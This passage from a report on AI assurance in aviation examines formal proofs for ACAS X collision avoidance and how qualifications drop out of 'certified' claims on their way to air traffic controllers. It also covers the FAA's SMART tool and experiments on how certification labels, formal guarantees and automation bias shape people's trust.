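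This model assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, an intruder that keeps a constant velocity, and an equipped aircraft that doesn't turn. Its assumptions about the pilot are more realistic. The pilot may take up to five seconds to react to a first advisory and must then accelerate at a quarter g or more. The comparison used either an immediate response or a three-second delay.

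With the delay, about 15 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advice was not provably safe although some other advisory was. The other 97.7% includes both points where the table's advice was provably safe and points where no advisory could guarantee separation, and the published results don't give a count for each. Some of the counterexamples are probably false alarms, because Jeannin and colleagues treated an advisory as unsafe if following it indefinitely could lead to a near-collision, even if ACAS X would have corrected it in time.

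At least one case led to a real improvement. The equipped aircraft was climbing, the intruder was 1,200 feet above it and descending, and the two would have crossed safely. Following the table's advice, "do not climb", the pilot would have levelled off, and about 20 seconds later the aircraft would have been 67 feet apart vertically and less than a foot apart horizontally. The main cause was a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving that estimate.

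Later proofs have relaxed one of the strongest assumptions. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre within limits, perhaps out of confusion. They prove that from certain regions the pilot of the equipped aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near-collision. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable intruder. The proof does not show that a pilot under stress would find the safe manoeuvre. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which covers how to carry a proof over to a revised model, reuses the first of the ACAS X models and notes that the earlier proofs rest on assumptions about factors such as the pilot's reaction time.

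Christensen and colleagues take a different approach in their 2026 study of "safety nets". They run a network at every grid point of the original table and, wherever it gives the wrong advisory, store the correct one in a small extra table. The system checks the extra table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there. In the recommended designs, the network gets at least 97% of the points right. For HorizontalCAS, the network and extra table together take up almost a thousand times less space than the original table.

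The paper describes the outputs as "100% correct" across the grid and counts safety nets among the tools that "inherently guarantee safety". The first claim is justified if it means that the outputs match the original table at every grid point. But the claim about safety is too strong, because the safety net would copy any bad advice in the table. Jeannin and colleagues studied a different table, but their counterexample shows that an official table can contain such advice. The check also covers only the grid points, and real encounters will usually fall between them. An earlier safety net covered whole regions between the points, but only for aircraft at fixed speeds and the same altitude.

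### The proofs compared with fault tolerance

Mohapatra and colleagues feared that an inexperienced user would think a robustness certificate guarantees fault tolerance, a whole system's ability to keep working safely when parts of it fail. None of the guarantees described here covers the failure of a part. The proofs that include pilot delay come closest, since slow responses are a common human failing, but they still assume that the pilot eventually complies.

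Pilots do not always follow a collision avoidance system's advice. Cleaveland and colleagues recall the 2002 collision over Überlingen, which happened although TCAS had given instructions to both aircraft. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. A proof that the advice was safe if followed would not have covered that crew's decision.

The first row of the table lists what a fault-tolerant collision avoidance system would need. The other rows show what each piece of work covers or assumes.

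| | Sensors | Timing | Human response | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault tolerance** | Detects wrong or missing data and stays safe | Stays safe if an advisory is late or lost | Stays safe if the pilot is slow, makes a mistake or refuses | Another system or procedure takes over after a failure |
| Katz and colleagues | Small input changes at five points of one network | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
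| Bak and Tran | Assumed perfect | New advisory every second, with immediate effect | Exact and immediate compliance assumed | Not covered |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | Assumed perfect; attempt with 5% position error failed | New advisory every second | Small deviations; delay of up to three seconds for VerticalCAS, with an added rule | Not covered |
| Clavière and colleagues | Assumed perfect, with a range of 8,000 feet | Up to one second to compute each advisory | Exact compliance assumed | Suggested for unproved states, but not part of the proof |
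| Jeannin and colleagues | Assumed perfect | Advisory must stay safe even if no other follows; "clear of conflict" needs a follow-up after one second | Delay of up to five seconds in the model, then compliance | Not covered |
| Cleaveland and colleagues | Positions and speeds assumed known | Varies between models | Pilot assumed to choose a safe manoeuvre; intruder may interfere within limits | Not covered |
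| Christensen and colleagues | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Extra table corrects the network's known errors, but not errors in the original table |

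## How assurance claims reach air traffic controllers

Few controllers will read the theorem behind a certificate. They are more likely to see a sentence that several people have rewritten for different readers. If one writer cuts a qualification, the next may not know it existed. Mohapatra and colleagues worried about the user at the end of this process but did not describe the earlier steps. The invented example of the runway camera can show how the wording might change.

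### One claim in six versions

Suppose the camera's supplier publishes a paper reporting that its model has a certified accuracy of 70% on 1,000 test frames. The table shows how that result might be described at each step on its way to the controller's screen. All the wording is invented.

| Stage | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | "On 1,000 frames from one airfield in spring and summer, the smoothed model (σ = 0.5) had a certified accuracy of 70% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with α = 0.001." | Nothing, for a reader who knows the terms |
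| Supplier's brochure | "Certified robust: mathematically guaranteed against tampering on 70% of runway images." | The norm, radius, noise level and failure probability, and the airfield and seasons |
| Deployer's purchase file | "Resistance to image tampering: requirement met. The model is certified robust." | The 30% of frames that did not count towards certified accuracy |
| Safety assessment | "Hazard: false 'clear' after tampering with the video. Safeguard: certified model. Remaining risk: low." | Any hint that some tampering lies outside the guarantee |
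| Training slide | "The runway label comes from a certified AI model." | Tampering, the only subject of the guarantee |
| Screen | "CLEAR (certified)" | Whether this frame has a certificate at all |

A misleading claim can pass along this chain without anyone lying. The brochure is misleading because "tampering" covers far more than an ℓ2 change of 0.5, but its author could defend it by pointing to the paper. The buyer has to record whether the product meets a requirement, probably on a form that allows only yes or no, and the assessor then starts from the buyer's "yes".

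The training slide changes the claim's meaning most because it leaves out tampering, which the claim had been about until then. A trainee who reads only that the model is "certified" has to guess what it is certified to do, and the obvious guess is that it gives the right label. The screen then applies the word "certified" to live video, though the supplier may have certified only stored test frames.

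Some of these losses matter much more than others. A controller hardly needs to know that α was 0.001, but the words "spring and summer" could matter a great deal on the first day of snow, and they would fit easily on a slide.

The safety assessor has the best chance of catching the problem, because assessors are supposed to ask what a safeguard leaves out. An assessor who read the paper would see that the guarantee does not cover an attacker who replaces the whole frame, and would keep that hazard listed as unresolved. The example assumes that the assessor saw only the purchase file. It shows that a claim could become broader in this way without anyone acting in bad faith, but not how often this happens.

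### The double meaning of "certified"

In aviation, "certified" normally means that an authority has approved something, often a whole product for a stated use. In machine learning, it refers to a bound on one model's output, which a developer can calculate without involving any authority.

The collision avoidance system ACAS Xa shows how much work certification in the aviation sense can involve. Bianco, who spent 23 years in the FAA's air traffic organisation, describes the system's route to approval in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*. American and European standards bodies finished its minimum performance standards in September 2018, after years of simulation, flight testing and negotiation among manufacturers, operators, regulators and labour representatives. The FAA accepted the system under a Technical Standard Order, which sets a minimum standard for a type of aircraft equipment.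 The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, added it to its own standards in November 2022, and European approval followed in March 2025. Bianco counts 15 years from the first research to deployment.

That approval has limits too. ACAS X is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart, and it can't detect an aircraft that has no transponder. But these limits concern the product in use, so a pilot or controller would expect to learn about them, unlike an ℓ2 radius.

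A controller who sees "certified" on the invented runway display therefore has good reason to read it as regulatory approval. Controllers also know the word from their own careers, since a fully trained FAA controller is a "certified professional controller". The controller could then sensibly assume that somebody had examined what happens when the video freezes or snow covers the runway. That assumption fails only because the supplier meant something else by "certified". The words "robust" and "guaranteed" don't correct the misreading, because both could easily describe equipment that survives faults.

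Mohapatra and colleagues pictured an inexperienced user who does not understand the mathematics. But experience might not protect a controller from this mistake, because someone with 20 years in the job is used to reading "certified" as "approved".

Confusing the two meanings would do little harm if the invented system had both kinds of certification and the controller used it only as approved. It is more dangerous if the regulator has approved the camera only as an extra aid, or only for daylight, and the controller takes the word on the screen as permission to rely on the camera at night.

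Bianco's article also contains a mild example of research reaching an aviation audience without its qualifications. He presents Stanford and MIT publications on verifying ACAS Xu as a sign of the rigour behind the system, but doesn't mention how little some of those proofs covered, or the near-collisions that Bak and Tran found in the prototype. He also writes that onboard versions of ACAS X compress their tables with neural networks, which is doubtful because the networks in the published studies were research prototypes. A reader could easily conclude that the networks had been proved safe, though Bianco doesn't say so.

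### SMART and what it does

The FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) is an AI tool that plans the flow of air traffic but does not separate aircraft. Officials have had to explain its safety to controllers, airlines and Congress. The agency's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a "planning layer" and states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

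The FAA's fact sheet, its contract announcement, and the press coverage do not mention a robustness certificate for SMART, and none was found elsewhere. SMART is therefore an example of how people communicate assurance, not of anyone misreading a certificate.

The FAA announced the contract on 22 June 2026 in *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The supplier is Air Space Intelligence, which already sold route-planning software to airlines. According to MeriTalk, the contract runs for 12 years and is worth nearly $876 million. It covers SMART and a larger platform that will supply the data for managing air traffic nationwide.

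SMART went into use on 21 September for flights at three Washington-area airports: Reagan National, Dulles, and Baltimore/Washington. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed what the airspace can handle. Staff can then change routes or schedules hours or days ahead. On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending the tool to all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. In September, Kavi and Demirjian (2026) had reported in *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports* that nationwide use was expected by 2028.

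In *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, Pope (2026) describes how FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities that handle the affected airspace. Local managers then decide whether to act on them.

### What people said about its safety

Officials have mostly defended SMART by describing its role. At the launch, the FAA said that the tool does not control aircraft and that agency staff must review its recommendations (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). Thales and Air Space Intelligence, two companies that competed for the contract, had also said earlier that SMART would not replace controllers in second-by-second safety decisions, according to E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*.

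The FAA's argument is reasonable, and very different from a certificate, which describes how a model behaves, whatever its job. The argument is based on the job itself and would hold even if the model were mediocre, because a poor recommendation does less harm if a controller still has to keep the aircraft apart. But the argument relies on the people who review the recommendations, and it doesn't rule out indirect harm. A bad plan could send too many flights into one area and give the controllers there more work.

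The supplier's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said in the contract announcement that the FAA was adopting "commercially proven technology" and that the company would contribute to a safer airspace. The company does have a commercial record. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, visited Alaska Airlines, which has used the company's Flyways software since 2021 to suggest routes to its dispatchers. The airline says it saves about a million gallons of fuel a year.

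That record mainly supports a claim about efficiency at an airline with roughly 1,500 flights a day. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford expected SMART to manage the paths of 55,000 flights, and Rose reports doubts about whether the technology can scale that far. The phrase "commercially proven" leaves out what the product was proven to do and for whom, much as "certified" does on the invented training slide.

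Alaska's dispatchers were sceptical too. Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's operations control, told Rose that it took a while to convince them that the software was a "decision-making aid", but that they accepted it quickly once they saw results. Good results are a sensible reason to trust a tool for everyday use, but they provide little evidence about rare failures, because a tool that gives excellent advice on nearly every flight may still give dangerous advice in unusual conditions.

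The controllers' union was cautiously supportive in the spring. Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, described the union as a "partner" on SMART, according to Flying Magazine's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future*. He said the tool was for planning before the day begins and that "humans will separate airplanes". He also said "we should remain skeptics until it's actually in our hands". At the same event in April, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it would take time to develop the software, debug it and train people on it. He hoped to have it ready in two and a half years, but limited use began five months after the event.

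As the launch approached, airlines could not find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. After the launch, Representative Don Beyer said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries, as Graham (2026) reported on 2 October in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. A week later, Beyer was among more than two dozen lawmakers who asked the FAA to pause the tool.

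The lawmakers' letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) contains the most specific criticism. Its signatories had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports and knew of no effort to train staff. Several sources had told them that frontline safety workers heard about the launch "mere days in advance or not at all". The letter doesn't identify these sources, and outsiders would find it hard to check the claim that workers had no time to learn the system. The letter doesn't allege that SMART had given any unsafe advice.

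Rose (2026) reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that other critics were less worried about the tool itself than about the bigger problems of air traffic control, which they said it would not solve.

The FAA halted nearly all US departures for more than four hours on 13 November, three days after it announced the expansion. *60 AIR TRAFFIC CONTROLLERS DOUBT TRUMP ADMINISTRATION’S EXPLANATION FOR NATIONWIDE GROUND STOP* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin first said investigators couldn't rule out the AI system, then said that evening that they had found no evidence it was involved. *FAA AI Tool Launches Days Before 4,000-Flight Ground Stop* (Blake, 2026) reports that Duffy and Air Space Intelligence denied any connection and blamed overloaded communications switches, and that Mullin's department was still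 investigating. Neither outlet is a strong source, and the timing alone is poor evidence that SMART was at fault.

Raw Story alleged in the headline of *Shock as national plane grounding comes after union left out* (2026) that safety tests had gone ahead without a union. If this was the controllers' union, the allegation does not fit well with Daniels's description of a partnership, though the union's role could have changed between April and November.

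### The evidence in public

The FAA's published results concern time and fuel. The agency said that between 21 September and 10 November, SMART helped to reroute 180 flights and saved each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, and about 30 hours saved in total. These figures don't show how many recommendations staff rejected or why. That information would be more useful for judging both the tool and the people who check it.

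They also can't establish safety. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, the true rate of problems could still be one in 60, by the usual statistical rule of thumb.

The public also knows little about the human review. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, describes the specialists in Washington as responsible for "validating" the recommendations. A local manager receives a recommendation after the specialists have endorsed it and the command centre has passed it on, so the manager might well trust it more than a model's raw output. Whether it deserves that trust depends on what the specialists check, which the FAA's fact sheet and contract announcement don't explain. Each reviewer could also check less carefully, believing that another has looked closely, though nobody has reported that happening with SMART.

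The FAA could add to the confusion because it regulates American aviation and also bought and runs SMART. In the invented tower, the deployer and the regulator are separate organisations. A controller could reasonably assume that if the FAA uses a tool, it has approved that tool the way it approved ACAS Xa. The public announcements describe SMART's purchase and rollout but don't cite a published standard it had to meet, although the FAA may have applied internal standards.

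Accounts of SMART have already lost some details. The roughly $875 million pays for two platforms, but Kavi and Demirjian give it as the price of SMART. According to Pope, local managers decide whether to follow a recommendation, while Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, quotes a New York Times report that controllers can "heed or ignore" it. Practice may vary, or may have changed since September, but a controller whose manager has adopted a plan could have less freedom than that phrase suggests. Klawans also describes the tool as already in use in control towers. According to the FAA, specialists elsewhere use the software and the facilities receive recommendations. This error makes SMART sound closer to directing aircraft than it is, so lost details can cause needless alarm as well as false assurance.

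The lawmakers had also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards that SMART would have to meet before nationwide use. The FAA's November announcement did not answer their questions about testing and training (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). On 24 November, House Democrats were again asking for details of safety testing, training and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). The FAA announced the nationwide expansion 50 days after the launch. If the 90 days began at the launch, the evaluation will end around 20 December 2026, almost six weeks after the announcement.

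## What experiments show about how people read guarantees and labels

The evidence on false assurance is indirect, because none of the experiments described here tested whether people understand what a robustness certificate guarantees. It comes from studies in which members of the public rated AI products with certification labels, surveys about a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and studies of people working with automated aids that sometimes fail.

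Most of the label studies measure how much people say they trust a system. Fewer measure reliance, meaning whether people act on the system's output, and hardly any test whether people know what the label covers. People's trust ratings may not match their reliance. A controller might give the invented runway camera a high rating and still look at the video before every landing, or give it a low rating and stop looking because the shift is busy.

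### A "formally verified" robo-advisor

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing how people respond to a mathematical guarantee. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an online adviser should invest. For three groups the adviser was a program called FinBot, and for a fourth it was a human. One FinBot group was told nothing about the program's quality, another read that it was certified by TÜV, an inspection body best known in Germany for testing cars, and the third read that it was mathematically verified.

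The third group read that FinBot's "correct functioning" had been formally proven. The paper's own example of such a proof is much narrower. It would show that the program recommends a low-risk portfolio to every client who dislikes risk, but not that the investments are any good. A participant who decided that FinBot was sound in general would only have believed the text, which claimed more than the proof would establish, much as the invented camera brochure claimed more than its theorem.

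Even so, the guarantee barely affected how people rated FinBot. On a scale of 1 to 5, average trust was 3.04 with the proof and 3.16 with no information, a difference that could easily be chance. Ratings of dependability were almost identical. People with the verified FinBot invested €56,020 on average, against €51,673 for those told nothing, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Judging by the published spread, the true effect could plausibly be anything from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more.

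Tausch and colleagues point instead to the medians, €65,000 and €50,000, and suggest that the proof may have influenced behaviour without people noticing. That is possible, but participants favoured round sums, so a few people choosing differently could move a median by thousands of euros. A test that compared ranks found no clear difference. Participants also had no real money at stake.

The proof did change how well people thought they understood the adviser. When they rated how clearly they understood its workings, purpose and limits, the average was 2.95 with no information, 3.16 with the TÜV certificate and 3.30 with the proof. The kind of quality assurance accounted for about 4% of the variation in these ratings (η² = 0.038), and the gap between the highest and lowest averages was roughly half a standard deviation. The study materials did not explain formal verification at any length,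 and the published results don't show whether the people who felt better informed knew more. If they didn't, the finding is more troubling than a rise in trust would have been, because someone who feels sure of a system's limits has little reason to ask about them.

An earlier study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), also found that seals on AI systems do little for trust. They generally made no difference, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants wanted verification the most, even though they understood verification seals the least.

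### Labels that raise stated trust

Other experiments found that labels work. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people chosen to match the Swiss population by age and gender. Each picked a high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and a low-stakes one, such as route planning, and rated both from 0 to 100. They then learned about a Swiss "Digital Trust Label", which covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Finally, they rated the same two uses again as if the AI had earned the label.

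Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8 points for high-stakes uses and 5 for low-stakes ones. The effect sizes (Hedges' g) ran from 0.27 to 0.51, described in the paper as small for low stakes and medium for high stakes, but the published averages and spreads for trust give about 0.5 in both cases. These effect sizes compare the average change with how much the changes varied from person to person. People's original ratings varied much more, and the nine-point rise in high-stakes trust is only about 0.3 of the standard deviation of those ratings.

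The study's design probably makes the label look more effective than it is. Every participant rated the AI twice and, between the ratings, answered questions about whether a label would make them more likely to accept its decisions. No comparison group gave a second rating without a label. The foundation behind the label also paid a small part of the survey's cost but had no role in the research.

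de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of repeated ratings in their first study by showing the label to only some of their 128 participants, whom they recruited largely through social media. Across three studies, a label increased trust and people's stated intention to use the AI. A label that listed the principles of trustworthy AI did so more than a plain one. Extra wording on a label thus won more confidence, and a supplier who adds detail can't assume that readers will become more careful.

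Participants in these studies also trusted unlabelled systems less after seeing a labelled one. For the invented tower, this suggests a different mistake from the one Mohapatra and colleagues feared. If the screen marked some frames "certified", a controller might distrust a correct label on an uncertified frame, even though a missing certificate is poor evidence of an error.

A label can change people's opinions of a product even when its ratings have no defined meaning. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Participants learned which seven criteria the label combined, but not how the criteria were weighted or what separated green from yellow. Pfeuffer had not set any thresholds between the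 colours. Trust, acceptance and intention to use were still higher when the label showed a better rating.

The evidence that the colours affected trust was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of about 7 × 10²³¹, but a Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favour an effect, and a huge one can accompany a modest change in ratings. Each person also saw all the colours in turn, so the differences between colours would have been hard to ignore. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly responded more strongly to the colours, trusting green products more and red ones less, even though the label stated no thresholds.

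Specialists may react differently if they think about how a label was awarded. *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* (2026) reports interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. The lay users were more positive about certification and took it as a clear sign that a system deserved trust, while the experts wanted to know how rigorous the certification process was. The samples were small, and the interviews yield no effect size. A controller could belong to either group, because controllers are experts on traffic but usually not on machine learning.

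It is unclear why labels raised trust in some studies and not in others. Disclaimers may be one reason. Tausch and colleagues told the TÜV group that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and told the proof group that verification did not ensure appropriate processes. No group read either claim without its warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings held trust down.

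### Reliance, and the effect of seeing errors

*Certified But Imperfect* (2026) surveyed 644 participants before and after they used an AI that identified bacterial infestations. According to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, before use, participants given a certified system trusted it more than those given an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and described themselves as less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). If the trust ratings varied about as much as those in the robo-advisor study, the difference in trust is around 0.4 of a standard deviation. After use, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either rating, and the system's reliability mattered most. A certified system that performed badly fell further short of expectations than an uncertified one, and this reduced trust.

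The same study found that certification helped in one respect, since users of an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. This measure, called relative AI reliance, covers only correct advice. The danger in the invented tower is a false "clear", so the relevant figure is how often people follow wrong advice, which the summary doesn't give.

In the robo-advisor experiment, investment results also affected trust more than assurances did. At the end, half the participants read that their adviser had gained 10% a year for five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed between the groups by 1.25 standard deviations, although the text attributed the outcome partly to the market. Tausch and colleagues had predicted that a loss would reduce trust in the verified adviser most, because the guarantee would have raised expectations. They found no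 clear sign of that, and if anything trust in the human adviser fell the most.

So experience seems able to correct the effect of a label, at least on what people say, but it can do so only if they see the errors. Suppose the invented camera gives one false "clear" in 20,000 landings and the airfield handles 100 a day. A controller who worked every shift would wait more than six months, on average, to see one. If the model fails only in snow, it would make no mistakes all summer, and the controller's confidence would be highest when the first snow fell. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that operators need to readjust their reliance whenever a system's performance fluctuates. When failures are rare, operators may have no evidence on which to base that adjustment.

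*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) found that people were slow to learn even when feedback came quickly. The study measured what people did instead of asking about trust. Over ten rounds, participants either made a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or delegated it to one of ten AI systems. Each system had a score for accuracy and another for data quality, which represented how well it would handle new cases. Some groups saw neither score, some saw only accuracy, and one saw both.

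With no information, people delegated too little when most systems were good and too much when many were bad, and they improved only slightly over the rounds. Seeing the accuracy score helped them a good deal. They didn't delegate more often, but they chose better systems when they did. They became worse at using the score as the share of bad systems grew. A deployer is in a similar position when a supplier publishes test accuracy but not how the model handles unfamiliar weather. The accuracy figure is useful to the deployer, but least so where poor products are common.

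The group that saw both scores was too cautious, which is the opposite mistake to false assurance. They avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with delegating everything.

### How people understand a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy resembles a robustness certificate more closely than a consumer label does. It is a mathematical guarantee that the result of an analysis would be nearly as likely if any one person's data were left out. An organisation achieves this by adding random noise, and a number called ε (epsilon) sets how near "nearly" is:

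probability of a result with your data ≤ e^ε × probability of that result without your data

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, adding or removing your data can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000. A company could describe all three systems as "differentially private", just as a supplier could call a camera "certified robust" at any radius. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2019) used the mathematics of differential privacy to derive robustness certificates for image classifiers, treating the pixels of an image like the records in a database.

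Differential privacy also has something like a threat model. In the local version, your phone adds noise before it sends anything, so the company never holds your true data. In the central version, the company collects the true data and adds noise only to what it publishes, so the guarantee doesn't protect you from a hacker who breaks into the company's database.

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *"I need a better description"*, surveyed 2,424 people about systems that use differential privacy. Respondents cared about the kinds of leak that differential privacy can prevent, and were more willing to share data when those leaks were less likely. But the descriptions that organisations use in practice gave them haphazard ideas of which leaks it prevents, and some of those ideas would be wrong for a given system, depending on where it adds noise. The survey is the best evidence here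 for the kind of misreading that Mohapatra and colleagues had in mind.

Better wording can help people understand a guarantee. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, ran four online experiments about a health app. People understood differential privacy better when a description explained its consequences for them instead of its definition or procedure. With those descriptions, they were also more willing to share data under local than under central differential privacy, which suggests that they understood which guarantee was stronger.

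In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tested ways of explaining ε to 963 people. Explanations that expressed it as odds worked better than either examples of the system's output or a standard description that left ε out. People who were told about ε became less willing to share their data as the protection got weaker, so at least some of them were using the number.

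Understanding may have little influence on what people decide, however. *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy* (Smart, Sood and Vaccaro, 2022) tested whether a company could persuade people to share more of their browsing history by explaining its privacy protection in a way that hid how weak it was. The explanations made little difference, and most people had decided whether to share before they learned of any protection. Like the robo-advisor result, this counts against the idea that a mathematical guarantee easily persuades people. The finding may not apply well to a control tower, though, because a controller has to decide what to do about the label on the screen, while someone with settled views on privacy can ignore the guarantee.

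### Automation bias and the evidence from controllers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss something because the aid didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow the aid's advice even though other evidence contradicts it. In the invented tower, a controller who cleared an aircraft to land because the label read "clear", even though a truck was visible on the video, would be making an error of commission.

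In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used a simple flight simulation to compare people who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid with people who had none. Those with the aid monitored the instruments less well. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and some followed its wrong advice even though other instruments, which were always correct, showed the opposite.

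Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft in simulated traffic. The controllers performed better and with less mental effort when the aid worked, but when it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without it. A good record can make the problem worse, because operators monitor a system less actively as it becomes more reliable (*To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, citing 1983 work by Lisanne Bainbridge).

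People relied too much on these aids even without a certificate, because the aids were usually right. A controller could therefore come to over-rely on the hypothetical camera without ever seeing the word "certified". To show that the word itself does harm, an experiment would have to compare equally accurate systems with and without that label.

There is also good evidence that controllers do not depend too heavily on automation. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 real-world alerts that warned US controllers of a possible conflict between aircraft. About 45% were false, and the worry was that controllers would learn to ignore the system. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did leave more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored the true ones or reacted more slowly. Often they had changed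 an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. They seem to have treated the system as a backup to their own judgement, which is how the invented runway label ought to be used.

Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2012) surveyed controllers for *Tipping Point*, a study of when they accept or reject automation. Acceptance fell once a tool began to take decisions away from them. The runway label only offers information, so controllers would probably accept it. Scepticism about automation makes blind faith in a certificate less likely, but it can be dangerous if a controller dismisses a correct "occupied" label.

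The two simulator experiments and the alert records don't really conflict. The alerts were wrong so often that controllers had good reason to keep checking, while the simulator aid gave its users reason to stop. A certified runway camera that is right nearly all the time would be more like the aid.

### Four explanations of the misreading

The word "guaranteed" may itself mislead readers. Verification seals appeal to people who barely understand them, and wording affects what people expect from differential privacy, which both fit this explanation. But participants who read of "formal guarantees" for FinBot trusted it no more than those who read nothing. The word may affect what people think a system protects them from more than it raises their general opinion of the system. A fair test would describe the same system as "guaranteed" to some readers and "tested" to others, then ask both groups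 which failures it could still have. The studies of labels and seals described here didn't do that.

There is better evidence that unfamiliar units cause confusion. People reason better about ε when they see it expressed as odds, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 is at least as obscure. The units could confuse a buyer who has to compare two suppliers' radii, but not the controller in the hypothetical tower, who sees no number.

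A 1999 study by Houston and Taylor, recounted by Tausch and colleagues, suggests that people overlook what a label leaves unsaid. Online shoppers who saw WebTrust, a seal meant to vouch for a website's security and business practices, expected better products. Houston and Taylor called this an "expectation gap", and mistaking a certificate of stability for a certificate of accuracy is the same kind of error. People also seem to assume moderate quality when a label is missing. In Pfeuffer's experiment, products with no label got about the same ratings as those with a yellow one.

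Yet people can notice an omission if they have time. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 members of the public for an hour or more each. Some pointed out that the label didn't show how often the AI was right, and warned that without such figures it could encourage "blind trust". One wanted a criterion that would distinguish an AI that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. Another admitted to often not reading such labels. Some familiar terms also didn't mean what participants expected. Only two of the 12 said that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected, compared with 11 for "security". Four did not find that "reliability" matched their idea of it. On this label, the term includes keeping the service running, which is different from giving correct answers.

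The belief that someone else has checked may matter most for controllers. One of those interviewees, who was not an expert, said the label gave "proof" that experts had tested the system. Most people in the accompanying survey wanted a government body (49%) or a non-governmental organisation (37%) to award it, and only 5% wanted a company to. This fits the finding that a seal works when people trust its issuer. However, the TÜV certificate for FinBot did not increase trust even though it carried a famous inspector's name, and the warning printed with it may explain why.

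Relying on others to check a system can be reasonable. Air traffic controllers can't personally test the radar, and in aviation "certified" normally does mean that an authority has examined the equipment. This reliance becomes a problem when each person assumes that someone else has checked. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid failed to report and to follow its wrong advice. Adding a second person therefore does not necessarily add an effective check, though the experiment doesn't show that crew members were counting on each other.

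## What an operator's display and training can do

A controller with an aircraft on final approach has few ways to respond to a doubtful runway label. They can look more closely at the video, call a driver on the radio, or tell the pilot to go around. Extra information on the screen helps only if it arrives in time and affects which of these the controller should choose.

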